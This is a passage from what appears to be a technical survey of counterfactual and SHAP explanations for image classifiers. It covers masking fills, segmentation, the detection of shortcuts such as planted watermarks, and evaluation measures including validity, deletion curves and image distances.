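With the blur, masking C leaves a score of 0.58, so C is no longer a counterfactual and its Shapley value halves. As with the lowered threshold, SEDC starts with C and ends up masking all three segments, which is a worse answer than one would expect from the table.

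With the black fill, masking any single segment changes the class. A and B each become counterfactuals, even though the classifier could do without either one. The Shapley values hardly change, because the extra drop is the same whichever segment is masked and the total they divide grows only from 0.66 to 0.68. A SHAP explanation can therefore look stable while the fill causes every class change.

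Some counterfactuals are also more sensitive to the choice of fill than others. Masking C had changed the class by only a small margin, so the little information left after blurring was enough to reverse the change. Masking A and B together still changed the class when the fill was a blur. Reporting the score after masking, along with the new class, would let readers see which counterfactuals are this sensitive.

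### The case for realistic fills

Chang and colleagues made the main early argument for generated fills in 2018. A classifier's behaviour on images unlike its training data is ill-defined, they argue, so no explanation should depend on such images. They define the score with a region hidden as an average over everything that could plausibly be there:

p(c | visible part) = E[ p(c | visible part, hidden part) ].

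Here p is the classifier's score for class c, and E averages over hidden parts drawn from a generative model conditioned on the visible part. This is close to how Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S).

One study compared six fills within the same search, which looks for the smallest region that keeps the class. Three were simple: the mean colour, a blur and random colours. The others used the visible part of the image: an average of the surrounding pixels and two neural networks for completing images. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the stronger network, called CA, did by far the best on a measure that rewards small regions with a high class score when cropped and enlarged, scoring −0.021 against 0.836 for the mean colour (lower is better). But it was the worst of the six at locating the object. The box around the pixels it marked as important failed to match the labelled object in 57.0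 percent of photographs, compared with 46.7 percent for the average of surrounding pixels. A box around the entire image would have failed in 59.7 percent.

Chang and colleagues reply that a small region sufficient for the class need not fill a hand-drawn box around the object. That is reasonable, but it means neither measure tests whether the fill has removed the evidence. In another test, they hid random pixels in 1,000 images and found that the class score stayed higher when the two neural networks filled in the pixels than when the simple fills were used. They count this in the networks' favour, since random removal should not erase the object, but a network that restored the hidden evidence would also do well on this test.

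Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting network, DeepFill, to three explanation methods, including LIME and the sliding grey patch of Zeiler and Fergus. The improvements were consistent but modest. LIME's error in locating objects fell from 28.05 to 26.55 percent, and the sliding patch's from 41.9 to 38.95 percent. When they removed pixels in order of importance, the remaining class score, where lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME. This test sets the removed pixels to zero, so the explanations are evaluated on the unrealistic images that inpainting is supposed to avoid. The most direct evidence is that, on 1,000 photographs, a grey patch placed entirely outside the object changed the class score by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one by 0.04.

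Realistic fills can also mislead. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the most plausible filling is another snout. Masking the snout then changes nothing, so an explanation will leave it out even if the classifier depends on it. Inpainting therefore shows the effect of replacing a part with what one would expect there, rather than the effect of removing it.

Filling becomes harder as more of the image is hidden. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave DeepFill only the bird from each of 50 photographs, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. They therefore prefer to remove the object and keep the background, while Chang and colleagues prefer to keep a small region and fill the rest. SHAP's formula requires scoring images with nearly everything hidden, and so do searches for a sufficient set.

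Generators have improved since, but they still make mistakes. When Hinns and Martens used Stable Diffusion 2 to replace the water around a boat with grass, in one picture it also altered the passengers' faces and wrote text across the grass. They report that such errors are slight when the segment is small and the generator gets no text prompt. Generators are also slow. DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics card, so filling LIME's usual 1,000 masked images would take more than three minutes.

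### A warplane that becomes a hummingbird

In the 2022 version of their paper, Vermeire and Martens blur the plane in a photograph labelled "warplane", and the label changes to "hummingbird". The change shows only that the blur destroyed some detail the classifier needed to give "warplane" the highest score, not that the classifier treats warplanes as similar to hummingbirds.

The blur probably contributed more to the new label. A blurred plane still looks like a soft body with wings against the sky, and photographs of hummingbirds often show blurred wings. In the 2020 version of the paper, the warplane's label changed to "wing" instead. A user would have had no reason to ask why the classifier did not choose either label.

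A few more queries could separate the effect of hiding the plane from the effect of the blur. If painting sky over the plane, greying it out and adding noise all remove the label "warplane", the plane matters whatever the fill. If "hummingbird" appears only with the blur, that label describes the blurred picture. Blurring an equally large piece of sky would show whether blur alone can change the class. SEDC-T with a sensible target, such as "airliner", would show which parts make the plane a military one, as long as the fill does not again produce the label by accident.

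### Where the segment boundaries fall

An explanation made of segments cannot be more precise than the segments. If a segment contains half an ear and some of the wall, the explanation cannot show which of the two mattered. Chockler and colleagues make this objection to LIME, which never refines the segments it receives. They cite a study of brain scans in which LIME performed poorly because the segments had no medical meaning.

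Segment boundaries can also change which explanation a search returns, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose the segmentation joins A and B of the cat image into one segment. Masking it lowers the score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for C, so SEDC now returns the joined segment instead of C. SHAP also ranks it first, with a value of 0.46, so the two methods no longer disagree. If the segmentation joins A and C instead, SEDC returns that pair, and the reader cannot see that A was unnecessary.

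Smaller segments avoid some of these mixtures, but they require more queries and each one means less to a reader. Methods that refine their regions during the search, such as ReX and ShapBPT, depend less on the initial segmentation.

Colour-based methods such as quickshift work on any image, but they don't detect objects, so they can merge a white dog with the snow around it or split a striped shirt into dozens of pieces. Segment Anything and similar models outline objects, which solves both problems when the outlines are right. Hinns and Martens also want each segment to have a name so that they can compare explanations across many images. They use DETR, a model trained on a dataset with 133 labels. The labels don't include watermarks, so DETR cannot find them. It also often labels zebras as horses.

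To find watermarks, they prompt a version of Segment Anything that accepts text with the word "watermark". This model outlines the wrong thing more often than DETR does. More importantly, a user has to suspect watermarks before asking for them. A colour-based method might separate a watermark from its background without a prompt, though it would not label it, so it seems wise to try both kinds of segments on an unfamiliar classifier. Object outlines also leave the clearest silhouettes under a flat fill, so they work better with inpainting or token dropping.

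### Repeating the analysis

The quickest check is to mask the same segments of a finished counterfactual with several other fills and see whether the class still changes, which takes one query per fill. The fills should leave different traces in the image. Black and grey patches have the same outlines and could give the same result for that reason alone, so blur, a flat colour and inpainting make a better set. If the class changes with all three, the segments probably matter. If it changes only with grey, as might happen with the background of the freight car, the grey patch itself is a more likely cause.

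This check cannot find counterfactuals that the first fill hid, so a full repeat is sometimes worthwhile. For the chihuahua, four SEDC searches that each found a two-segment answer would take at least 292 queries. A repeat of Kernel SHAP should use the same selections S with each fill, because otherwise the differences will include sampling error.

Two other queries are useful before any search. The first is the fully masked image. If its score for the original class is well above chance, the fill leaves evidence of that class in place. The second is an unrelated photograph with the same mask applied, which shows the effect of the mask alone. If that photograph is also classified as a "maze" or a "hummingbird", the label has little to do with the image being explained.

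Another comparison is to mask randomly chosen segments of the same image, with about the same total area as the explanation. If this changes the class as often as masking the explanation does, the class change is no evidence that the explanation found the right segments. The segments need to be varied as well as the fill, either by redrawing them with another method or by cutting each segment of the explanation in two and testing the halves separately. For example, if a segment covers an ear and part of the wall behind it, and masking the half with the ear is enough to change the class, the wall can be left out of the explanation.

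## Finding a classifier's errors and shortcuts

Developers can use explanations to debug a classifier. If masking a segment corrects a wrong label, the segment probably contains something that misled the classifier. Masking may also expose a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a classifier that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark will do well in testing as long as the test photographs have the watermark too.

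### Masking segments to correct a wrong label

Vermeire and Martens tried to correct MobileNet V2's errors on ImageNet photographs with 20 different labels. They took the images from the five most common types of error for each label, 2,121 in all, and ran SEDC-T on each with the correct class as the target. The search reached the correct class within 15 seconds for 1,831 images, or 86 percent.

Some examples suggest a plausible cause of the misclassification. When the classifier labelled a photograph of a beacon "missile", the search selected part of the sky, where the clouds resemble a missile's exhaust plume. In photographs of revolvers labelled "pencil sharpener", it selected the cylinder. SEDC-T also found an explanation for 29 of 30 tigers labelled "tiger cat". In the examples shown, the explanation consists of parts of the tiger, such as its head and fur, rather than the background.

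The more striking errors were rare. The classifier labelled only four revolvers "pencil sharpener", and "missile" was not among the five most common wrong labels for beacons. The common errors were less surprising, such as 111 acoustic guitars labelled "electric guitar" and 99 beach wagons labelled "minivan". With classes this similar, the correct one probably had a high score already, so masking a little of the image could put it ahead. Repeating the searches with another similar class as the target would have been a useful check. If SEDC-T reached that class just as often, the 86 percent would mostly show how easily masking switches a label between similar classes.

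The search failed for 36 of the 57 computer mice labelled "desk", 27 of the 65 labelled "desktop computer", and 13 of the 33 military uniforms labelled "bearskin", a tall fur hat. Vermeire and Martens point out that these labels are arguably correct. The photographs show a desk or a computer as well as the mouse, which is so small that the search has to hide much of the picture. But these three types of error account for only 76 of the 290 failures. Masking improved the correct class's score relative to the wrong one's in 289 of the 290, as expected, because the search chooses segments for that effect.

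A successful search finds a change to the image that corrects the output, but not why training led to the error. The classifier may confuse revolver cylinders with pencil sharpeners because the training set had few close-ups of revolvers, because many of the sharpeners in it had similar round parts, or because the network loses the details that distinguish the two. Each cause would need a different repair. Vermeire and Martens suggest adding training photographs that focus on the cylinder, but they did not retrain the classifier to test this.

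The method also requires a known error. A shortcut usually gives correct labels during development, so a developer would not know which images to examine.

### Counting class changes by name

Hinns and Martens look for shortcuts by explaining many images and counting which features recur. A watermark may appear in any corner, so they count segments by name instead of position. They call the result a counterfactual frequency (CoF) table and build it as follows:

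1. Divide each image into named segments, such as "rock" or "sea".
2. Edit one segment at a time and query the classifier.
3. For each name, count the edits that changed the class.

For a name l, the count is

CoF(l) = Σₓ Σⱼ 1[segment j of image x has the name l, and editing it changes the class],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An image can add several class changes to the table, but two segments that change the class only when edited together add nothing. A high count does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, since editing a horse's head ought to affect the label "horse". A person still has to decide which features should not matter.

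In their simplest test, Hinns and Martens gave each class of handwritten digit its own background colour. A network trained on these images was soon almost 100 percent accurate. They then changed each background to the next digit's colour, and the table lists "background" at 100 percent for all ten digits. The background was the only segment in each image, so it would account for every class change even if there were few. The type of edit is still informative because, as Hinns and Martens note, an importance map could show that the background mattered, but not that its colour did.

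Hinns and Martens next used photographs of six actions from the Biased Action Recognition dataset. All the training photographs of climbing show rock walls, while the test photographs show other settings, such as indoor climbing walls. The network was 99.43 percent accurate on the training photographs and 21.41 percent accurate on the test photographs, not much better than the 17 percent expected from guessing. They blurred the segments of the training photographs one at a time. For climbing, blurring rock accounted for 46.2 percent of the class changes, followed by blurring trees at 11.7 percent.

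The table thus pointed to the rock without using the test photographs. But rock often fills much of a climbing photograph, and blurring such a large area might change the label even if the classifier had no shortcut. Some other actions had few class changes. For one action, the top three segment names were water, with two changes, and "teddy bear" and grass, with one each. A classifier can depend heavily on the setting and still produce few class changes when only one segment is blurred at a time.

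For ImageNet photographs of rowing boats, Hinns and Martens used an image generator to replace the water with grass. ResNet-50's label changed for 68.8 percent of the segments named "river" and 71.5 percent of those named "sea". In one example, the new label was "tub". This tests for a shortcut more directly than blurring does, because a classifier that recognises the boat itself should give the same label when the background changes. However, the grass adds evidence for other classes, and the generator's mistakes may affect the label. Replacing the water with different water would have shown how many label changes came from the editing alone.

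### How often a watermark matters

The ranking in the boat results also depends on the denominator. Replacing rivers caused 55.1 percent of all the class changes and replacing seas caused 44.9 percent, so "river" ranks first by share of changes, even though replacing a sea was slightly more likely to change the label.

The denominator matters even more when a shortcut is rare. Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10 percent of the horse photographs in a training set of horses and zebras, which was about 5 percent of all the images. The resulting classifier was about 95 percent accurate. They then painted over the watermarks with a generator and blurred the other segments, one at a time. Scaled to 1,000 images, the results for trees and watermarks are:

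| Segment | Images containing it | Class changes | Share of all images | Share of images containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | about 325 | 53 | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| watermark | about 49 | 12 | 1.2% | 24.5% |

The two percentages for each segment come from Hinns and Martens. The other figures follow from those percentages if no image contains two segments with the same name.

The watermark ranks seventh as a share of all images, behind segments such as trees, grass and fences, but first as a share of the images in which the segmentation model found a watermark. The first share measures how many of the classifier's current decisions depend on watermarks, and the second measures how much a watermark matters when there is one. The second is more useful for finding rare shortcuts, particularly if watermarks might become more common in the photographs the classifier receives.

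Even the second measure does not single out the planted shortcut. "Banner" scores 23.8 percent, "rock" 21.7 and "sand" 21.2, although Hinns and Martens planted none of these. The table includes any name that occurs in at least 20 images, and in a group of 20 a single class change adds five percentage points. A developer who didn't know about the watermarks would have almost as much reason to investigate banners. Hinns and Martens do not report the same table for a classifier trained without watermarks. It would help, because the watermark score should then fall while the banner score should not.

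Hinns and Martens also tested whether the watermark's position mattered, using images with watermarks spread evenly over the four corners. The left-hand corners caused slightly more class changes, which they think deserves further analysis. Their percentages for the four corners (29.6, 25.9, 22.2 and 22.2) match 8, 7, 6 and 6 class changes out of 27. If those are the actual counts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

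### Averaging importance scores instead

Painting over a watermark left the class unchanged about three quarters of the time, probably because the horse itself was enough for the label. SHAP can detect a shortcut in such cases. Suppose a watermark adds 0.20 to the "horse" score whatever else is visible, and the full score is 0.95. Removing the watermark lowers the score to 0.75, so the class stays the same and the CoF table doesn't record the watermark's effect. SHAP assigns the watermark 0.20, and averaging the watermark's SHAP values over many images would reveal the shortcut.

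Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, later proposed a table of this kind, partly because counterfactual searches are slow and find no explanation for some images. The table can use SHAP values, although their experiments used layer-wise relevance propagation and similar methods. For a named segment with Z pixels, they calculate

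ā = (1/Z) Σ A(p),

where A(p) is the importance of pixel p and the sum covers the segment's pixels. They then take the absolute value and average it over all images with a segment of that name. Dividing by Z helps small features stand out. For example, a watermark with a total of 0.10 on 1 percent of the pixels would rank above a horse with 0.60 on 40 percent. But the result is no longer a share of the class score, and the absolute value hides whether the segment counted for or against the class.

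Hinns and Martens tested the table by putting watermarks on a varying share of the zebra photographs in a training set of horses and zebras. The watermark's importance was clear once about 15 percent of the zebra photographs had one. At 25 percent, accuracy on marked and unmarked test images still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The difference eventually reached 50 points, when the classifier labelled every unmarked animal "horse". Importance scores can therefore reveal a shortcut before it causes many errors. However, Hinns and Martens again prompted the segmentation model for watermarks, so they did not test whether the scores reveal unsuspected shortcuts.

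They also compared two classifiers on the action photographs, one trained on the biased set and one whose training set included some of the less biased test photographs. The person was more important to the second classifier for climbing, diving and fishing, while rock, water and sea were generally less important. This comparison is easier to interpret than one classifier's scores, but it requires a second, less biased classifier.

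Tests of other attribution methods give mixed results. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The attributions matched the background well, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98, compared with almost zero for random attributions. But the paper also tested the attributions on users, and warns that a method that reveals a shortcut may not lead to reliable decisions.

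Finding a shortcut is harder when nobody knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues this from tests that include bone-age X-rays in which a tag was associated with one age group. It also reports that attributions can suggest a shortcut in a classifier that has none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes testing them by comparing explanations from classifiers with and without a shortcut. Unknown shortcuts are also a problem for CoF tables.

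Class changes may be more useful for repairing a classifier than for finding its faults. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting strong shortcuts with few training images. The most consistently effective method added counterfactual images to the training data. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent test would be valuable. Most of the other methods needed labels showing which images contained the shortcut. Grouping similar importance maps was meant to produce these labels automatically, but it worked poorly for complex features and for shortcuts with few exceptions in the data. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) also builds training images from class-changing regions to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

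### Planted shortcuts tested with both methods

Attribution methods can locate a planted shortcut even when they use segments that match objects. *H-Sets* (2026) groups pixels with Segment Anything and measures interactions between them. In its example, a network had learned to classify handwritten digits by a decoy patch, and the method marked the patch even though the digit was clearly visible.

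*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared counterfactual edits with Kernel SHAP on classifiers that received both an image and a text. In a set of handwritten digits, 2 percent of the inputs had a 3-by-3-pixel marker in one corner that indicated the digit 0. In a set of 2,182 chest X-ray studies, 6 percent had a hospital's mark that indicated "abnormal". Of the cases with such a shortcut, the tests included only those in which the classifier had followed it despite contrary evidence.

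Their own method uses diffusion models to edit the image and the text until the class changes. They measured how well each method located the image markers by overlap, which is the area shared by the marker and the selected region divided by the total area the two cover. They also tested whether each method could distinguish shortcut cases from ordinary ones. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

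| Method | Overlap, digits | Overlap, X-rays | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| InterSHAP | none | none | 0.985 | 1.000 |

Counterfactual edits located the markers far more accurately than Kernel SHAP, but overlap is a strict measure for such a small marker. A 5-by-5-pixel square containing the whole digit marker would score only 9/25, or 0.36, but a person looking at it would still notice the marker. The choice of cases also favoured counterfactuals, because the classifier had followed the shortcut against the other evidence. When that evidence supports the same class, as with most of the watermarked horses, removing the shortcut may not change the label.

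The Shapley-based method InterSHAP did almost exactly as well at detection as the counterfactual edits. It divides the score among the image, the text and their interaction, so it can reveal an unusual reliance on the image but cannot show which part of the image causes it. The samples, with at most 15 digit inputs and 10 X-ray studies in each group, were too small to establish that the two methods are equally good.

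Hasić and colleagues' method also divides the score among the image, the text, and their interaction. Once it has found an edited image and text that change the class, it calculates these shares by restoring the original image and the original text separately. The shares are the dividends described earlier, with two players instead of many segments. The edits then show a developer what to inspect. The method takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, which is practical for auditing selected cases but slow for a large collection.

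The detection test also depends on the shortcut being rare. It flags an input when the contributions of image, text and interaction differ from those of most inputs in a reference set. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may therefore look normal.

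## How to judge an explanation

No single test can show that an explanation of an image classifier is good. Chockler and colleagues observe that researchers disagree about what an explanation is and how best to evaluate one. The usual measures assess whether an explanation agrees with the classifier, how small it is, how much it changes the image and how plausible the result looks. A method tends to do best on the measure closest to its own objective, so a high score often reflects the choice of measure more than the quality of the explanation. Studies with people, which test whether an explanation helps them, are rarer.

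### Validity

Validity is the share of explanations that really change the class. If c(x) is the class predicted for an image x, and x′ is the altered version of x, then over M images

validity = (1/M) Σ 1[c(x′) ≠ c(x)].

For a search with a target class, the condition is that c(x′) equals the target.

This measure can expose explanations that have little to do with the classifier. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained an image generator to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of lungs with pneumonia, and the reverse. A standard generator, trained only on the two collections of X-rays, changed the classifier's prediction for 37.75 percent of the test images. Adding the classifier's scores to the training objective raised the figure to 94.68 percent. Learning what distinguishes the two collections was evidently not enough to show what the classifier responds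 to.

SEDC's validity of 100 percent doesn't show that it performs well, because the method stops only when the predicted class changes. Nothing in SHAP ensures a class change, so its validity of 44.75 percent in the size-matched benchmark is informative.

Validity can also be overstated if it leaves out the images for which the search found no counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a failure rate of 22 percent on handwritten digits for one method based on a generative model. A method that fails on difficult images could still reach perfect validity on the rest, so the failures should count against it. Even with failures counted, an invisible adversarial change is as valid as an informative one.

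### Insertion and deletion curves

Validity requires a definite set of segments, and a SHAP ranking does not say where to stop. Insertion and deletion curves evaluate the whole ranking instead. For the insertion curve, one starts with a fully masked image, reveals the pixels from the highest-ranked down, and records the class score along the way. For the deletion curve, one starts with the original image and masks the pixels in the same order. The two measures are the areas under these curves:

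insertion = ∫₀¹ v(S_q) dq, and

deletion = ∫₀¹ v(N \ S_q) dq,

where S_q is the highest-ranked fraction q of the image. If the ranking puts the most important pixels first, the score should rise quickly in the insertion curve and fall quickly in the deletion curve. High insertion and low deletion are therefore supposed to be good.

The three-segment cat image has only three different cases, because A and B are interchangeable. If the segments are equally large and straight lines connect the scores, the areas are:

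| Order | Scores while revealing | Insertion | Scores while masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.02, 0.48, 0.48, 0.68 | 0.437 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.22, 0.02 | 0.417 |
| C, A, B | 0.02, 0.22, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.417 | 0.68, 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.437 |
| A, C, B | 0.02, 0.48, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.503 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.503 |

No order is best on both the deletion and insertion measures. SHAP's order, A, B, C, has the best deletion score because it masks both redundant segments, A and B, before C. The order A, C, B has the best insertion score because A and C are enough for "cat", but it has the worst deletion score because B remains visible after A and C are masked.

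The order that begins with C is not the best on either curve, even though C is the only segment that changes the class when masked alone. The curves average the score over every stage of masking and do not reflect when the class changes. They therefore suit methods that rank pixels by their effect on the score, and they can evaluate an evidence counterfactual only if someone also ranks the remaining segments.

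Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the original image's score, while Rashid and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

### The dispute over deletion scores

Chockler and colleagues reject the deletion score as a measure of explanations. They argue that it assumes an image contains only one region sufficient for its class, or that the method finds only one. For their starfish photograph, which has four such regions, ReX's ranking got a very good insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, because the class score stays high until the masking has damaged all four. A photograph of a bison with a single important region got a deletion score of 0.1. They conclude that a low deletion score reflects how the model handles certain types of images, not the quality of the explanation.

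Their own results can test this claim. If the classifier and the images strongly influence the deletion scores, then changing the images should shift the scores of all methods together. They did shift together in all 25 comparisons. With each of the three networks, every method had a higher deletion score on the ImageNet photographs than on those from Pascal VOC.

If the score reflected only the classifier and the images, however, all methods should score about the same on the same photographs with the same network. They do not. These are the averages for seven of the nine methods with ResNet50 on Pascal VOC:

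| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Share of the image needed to keep the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.22 | 0.215 | 4.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.05 | 0.276 | 8.3% |
| LIME | 0.96 | 0.233 | 11.2% |
| RISE | 0.94 | 0.226 | 12.7% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.59 | 0.065 | 38.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.53 | 0.295 | 39.4% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.19 | 0.194 | 77.4% |

The deletion scores range from 0.065 to 0.295, so the ranking matters. It also matters within the single cat image, where scores for one classifier range from 0.417 to 0.503. Redundant regions explain why one photograph has a higher deletion score than another, but the score is still meaningful for comparing methods on the same photographs.

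A low deletion score may mean that the ranking found the evidence, or only that masking in that order made the picture unrecognisable. Kernel SHAP's ranking was close to random in these tests, yet its deletion score was lower than those of ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM. GradientSHAP had the lowest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and image collection, although on Pascal VOC its ranking needed more than a third of the image to restore the class. Both methods probably mask pixels scattered over the whole picture, and scattered masks disturb a convolutional network quickly, as Balasubramanian and Feizi found with random squares. Including a random ranking in the comparison, or masking whole segments instead of single pixels, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

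Chockler and colleagues keep the insertion score, on which ReX does best, but redundancy affects that score too. In the starfish photograph, inserting just one of the four regions is enough to raise the class score. The deletion score penalizes a ranking more for missing redundant evidence than the insertion score does, so reporting both is more informative than dropping either.

### Size and irreducibility

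People can take in a small explanation more easily than a large one. The simplest measures of size are the number of segments and the area:

area(E) = number of pixels in E / number of pixels in the image.

Judging an explanation by its number of segments favours SEDC, which tries small sets first, but the number depends on how finely the segmentation divides the picture. Merging neighbouring segments in pairs could halve it without making the explanation more precise. Measuring area avoids this problem and favours ReX, which can narrow an explanation to a few pixels. A tiny area is not always helpful, though, because a person may not recognise what those pixels show.

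The size of a counterfactual and the size of a sufficient set are not comparable, because the two sets do different things. In the cat image, masking one segment is enough to change the class, but two segments are needed to keep it when everything else is masked. The counterfactual's smaller size does not make it a better explanation. A SHAP attribution has no size until someone chooses a cutoff. Chockler and colleagues gave every method a size by extracting a sufficient set from its ranking, but they thereby evaluated all the methods by ReX's objective.

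Averages can also hide a lot of variation. On Pascal VOC with ResNet50, LIME's explanations covered 11.2 percent of the image on average, but the standard deviation was 16.2 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 5.1 for ReX, so some of LIME's explanations would cover a large part of the photograph.

Judging explanations by irreducibility favours methods that check the subsets of their answers. Irreducibility doesn't show which answer is smallest or most useful, since both C and the larger set {A, B} are irreducible in the cat image.

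### Distance from the original image

Counterfactual images should also stay close to the original. The two simplest distances add up the differences between pixel values:

L1 = Σ |xₚ − x′ₚ|, and

L2 = √( Σ (xₚ − x′ₚ)² ),

where xₚ is the value of pixel p. The two can disagree about which change is smaller. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing 4 pixels by 0.5 each gives an L1 of 2 and an L2 of 1, while changing 100 pixels by 0.05 each gives an L1 of 5 and an L2 of 0.5. L1 favours the few large changes and L2 the many small ones, which a person might not even notice.

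SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images by their average brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = [ (2μμ′ + a)(2τ + b) ] / [ (μ² + μ′² + a)(σ² + σ′² + b) ].

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ² and σ′² are their variances, τ is the covariance between them, and a and b are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The final score is the average over all windows. Many papers report 1 − SSIM instead, so that it works like a distance.

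LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal values:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Pₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ∘ (fₗₚ − f′ₗₚ) ‖².

Here, fₗₚ is the normalised list of values at position p in layer l for the original image, f′ₗₚ is the same for the altered one, and Pₗ is the number of positions in the layer. The weights wₗ come from people's judgements of which images look alike. LPIPS therefore matches human perception better than pixel differences do, but it adds another network that is hard to inspect. For this reason, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* used L2 to guide its search and LPIPS only to evaluate the results.

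All these distances favour small edits over masking. They are also a poor guide to the best fill for a masked segment. A blurred segment is usually closer to the original than a grey one, but it may be closer because it still contains the evidence the mask was supposed to hide. SHAP produces no altered image, so the distances do not apply to it.

A tiny edit that leaves the class unchanged is useless, and so is a class change that replaces the whole picture. The medical study therefore combines the two requirements:

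success(x, x′, t) = 1 if c(x′) ≠ c(x) and d(x, x′) < t, and 0 otherwise,

where d is any of the distances and t is the limit. The choice of t can decide which method wins. On the skin photographs, value transfer from complete explanations was ahead under a strict limit and the generative methods under a loose one. Plotting the success rate for every t avoids choosing a limit that suits one method.

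The distance between each edited image and its original doesn't show whether a generator makes the same change to every image. The medical study tested for this by measuring the distances between images before and after editing. The images edited by the generative adversarial network were much more alike than the originals. The study suggests that the generator had learned a single shortcut for changing the class.

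### Plausibility

Delaney and colleagues distinguish three views of what makes a counterfactual plausible: it is close to the original, it resembles the data the classifier was built for, or it is a typical member of its new class. Distance metrics measure closeness, but the other two views need different measures.

One of these, called IM1, trains one autoencoder on images of the original class and another on images of the new class, and compares how well they reconstruct the counterfactual:

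IM1 = ‖x′ − R_new(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − R_old(x′)‖²,

where R_new(x′) and R_old(x′) are the two reconstructions. A value below 1 means that the counterfactual fits the new class better than the old one. But it can fit neither class well and still score below 1, because the measure is only a ratio.

Another measure, R%-substitutability, uses the counterfactuals as training data for a simple classifier, which labels each real test image according to the most similar counterfactual. The score is the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on real images. With 50 typical handwritten digits as training data, the classifier labeled 75.57 percent of 10,000 test digits correctly. Counterfactuals that led to half that accuracy would score 50 percent.

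Plausibility measures favour generative models, which are designed to produce images like the real ones. A photograph with a segment greyed out will usually score badly, although the grey area may show exactly which part the classifier needed. A program could also pass most plausibility tests without explaining anything, by ignoring the original photograph and returning a typical image of the new class.

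### Stability, overlap and cost

An explanation that changes from run to run is hard to trust. Methods without random sampling, such as SEDC and Partition SHAP, are more stable than Kernel SHAP and LIME. But a stable explanation can still be wrong, since a program that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable.

Several measures compare the explanation with an outline that a person has drawn around the object. If S is the explanation and G is the outlined area, the two most common are

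inside share = |S ∩ G| / |S|, and

IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|.

IoU (intersection over union) is the "overlap" used earlier for planted watermarks and markers. Suppose the object fills 30 percent of the picture, and the explanation is a patch inside it that covers 3 percent of the picture. The inside share is 100 percent, but the IoU is 0.10. An explanation that covers the whole object and an equally large area of background has an inside share of 50 percent and an IoU of 0.50. The inside share therefore suits ReX's small regions, while IoU suits methods that mark the whole object, such as ShapBPT. For rankings, Rashid and colleagues calculate the IoU at every cutoff and report the average and the maximum. The maximum is optimistic, because a user without the object's outline cannot know which cutoff produces it.

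Both measures can give a correct explanation a low score. If a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, an explanation that marks only the watermark scores zero. Rashid and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the outline and what the model has learned should not bias the comparison, because all methods face the same conditions. But those conditions still favour methods that follow object outlines, such as ShapBPT. Overlap is convincing evidence mainly when the experimenter knows which pixels determine the classifier's score, as with the ideal linear model.

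The number of queries matters to anyone who pays for each one. SEDC usually needs fewer when changing the class takes only a few segments, and sampling methods with a fixed budget usually need fewer when the evidence is spread out. Running times are harder to compare because they depend on the computer and on which steps are timed. In Chockler and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM produced its ranking almost instantly, but extracting a sufficient set from it brought the total to about 4 seconds, compared with 6 for ReX. Generative methods also need training. Mertes and colleagues' approach requires a separate model for each pair of classes, or k(k − 1)/2 models for k classes, so ImageNet's thousand classes would require 499,500 models.

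### The smallest edit or the most plausible image

According to *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a paper on retinal images, counterfactual changes should be minimal, realistic and meaningful. These aims often conflict. The smallest edit that changes the class moves the image just across the classifier's decision boundary, where it is least typical of its new class. Making it more typical requires a larger change from the original.

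The conflict is explicit in one of the methods that Delaney and colleagues tested, called VLK, which searches for the image that minimises

c · L_pred + β · L1 + L2 + L_AE + L_proto.

The first term encourages a change to the new class, and the weight c sets its importance. The L1 and L2 terms keep the image close to the original, and β sets the balance between them. L_AE is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is low for images like the training data. L_proto is the distance to a prototype of the new class, which is the average encoding of the five nearest examples. Moving the image towards the prototype normally moves it away from the original, so the weights determine which criterion has more influence.

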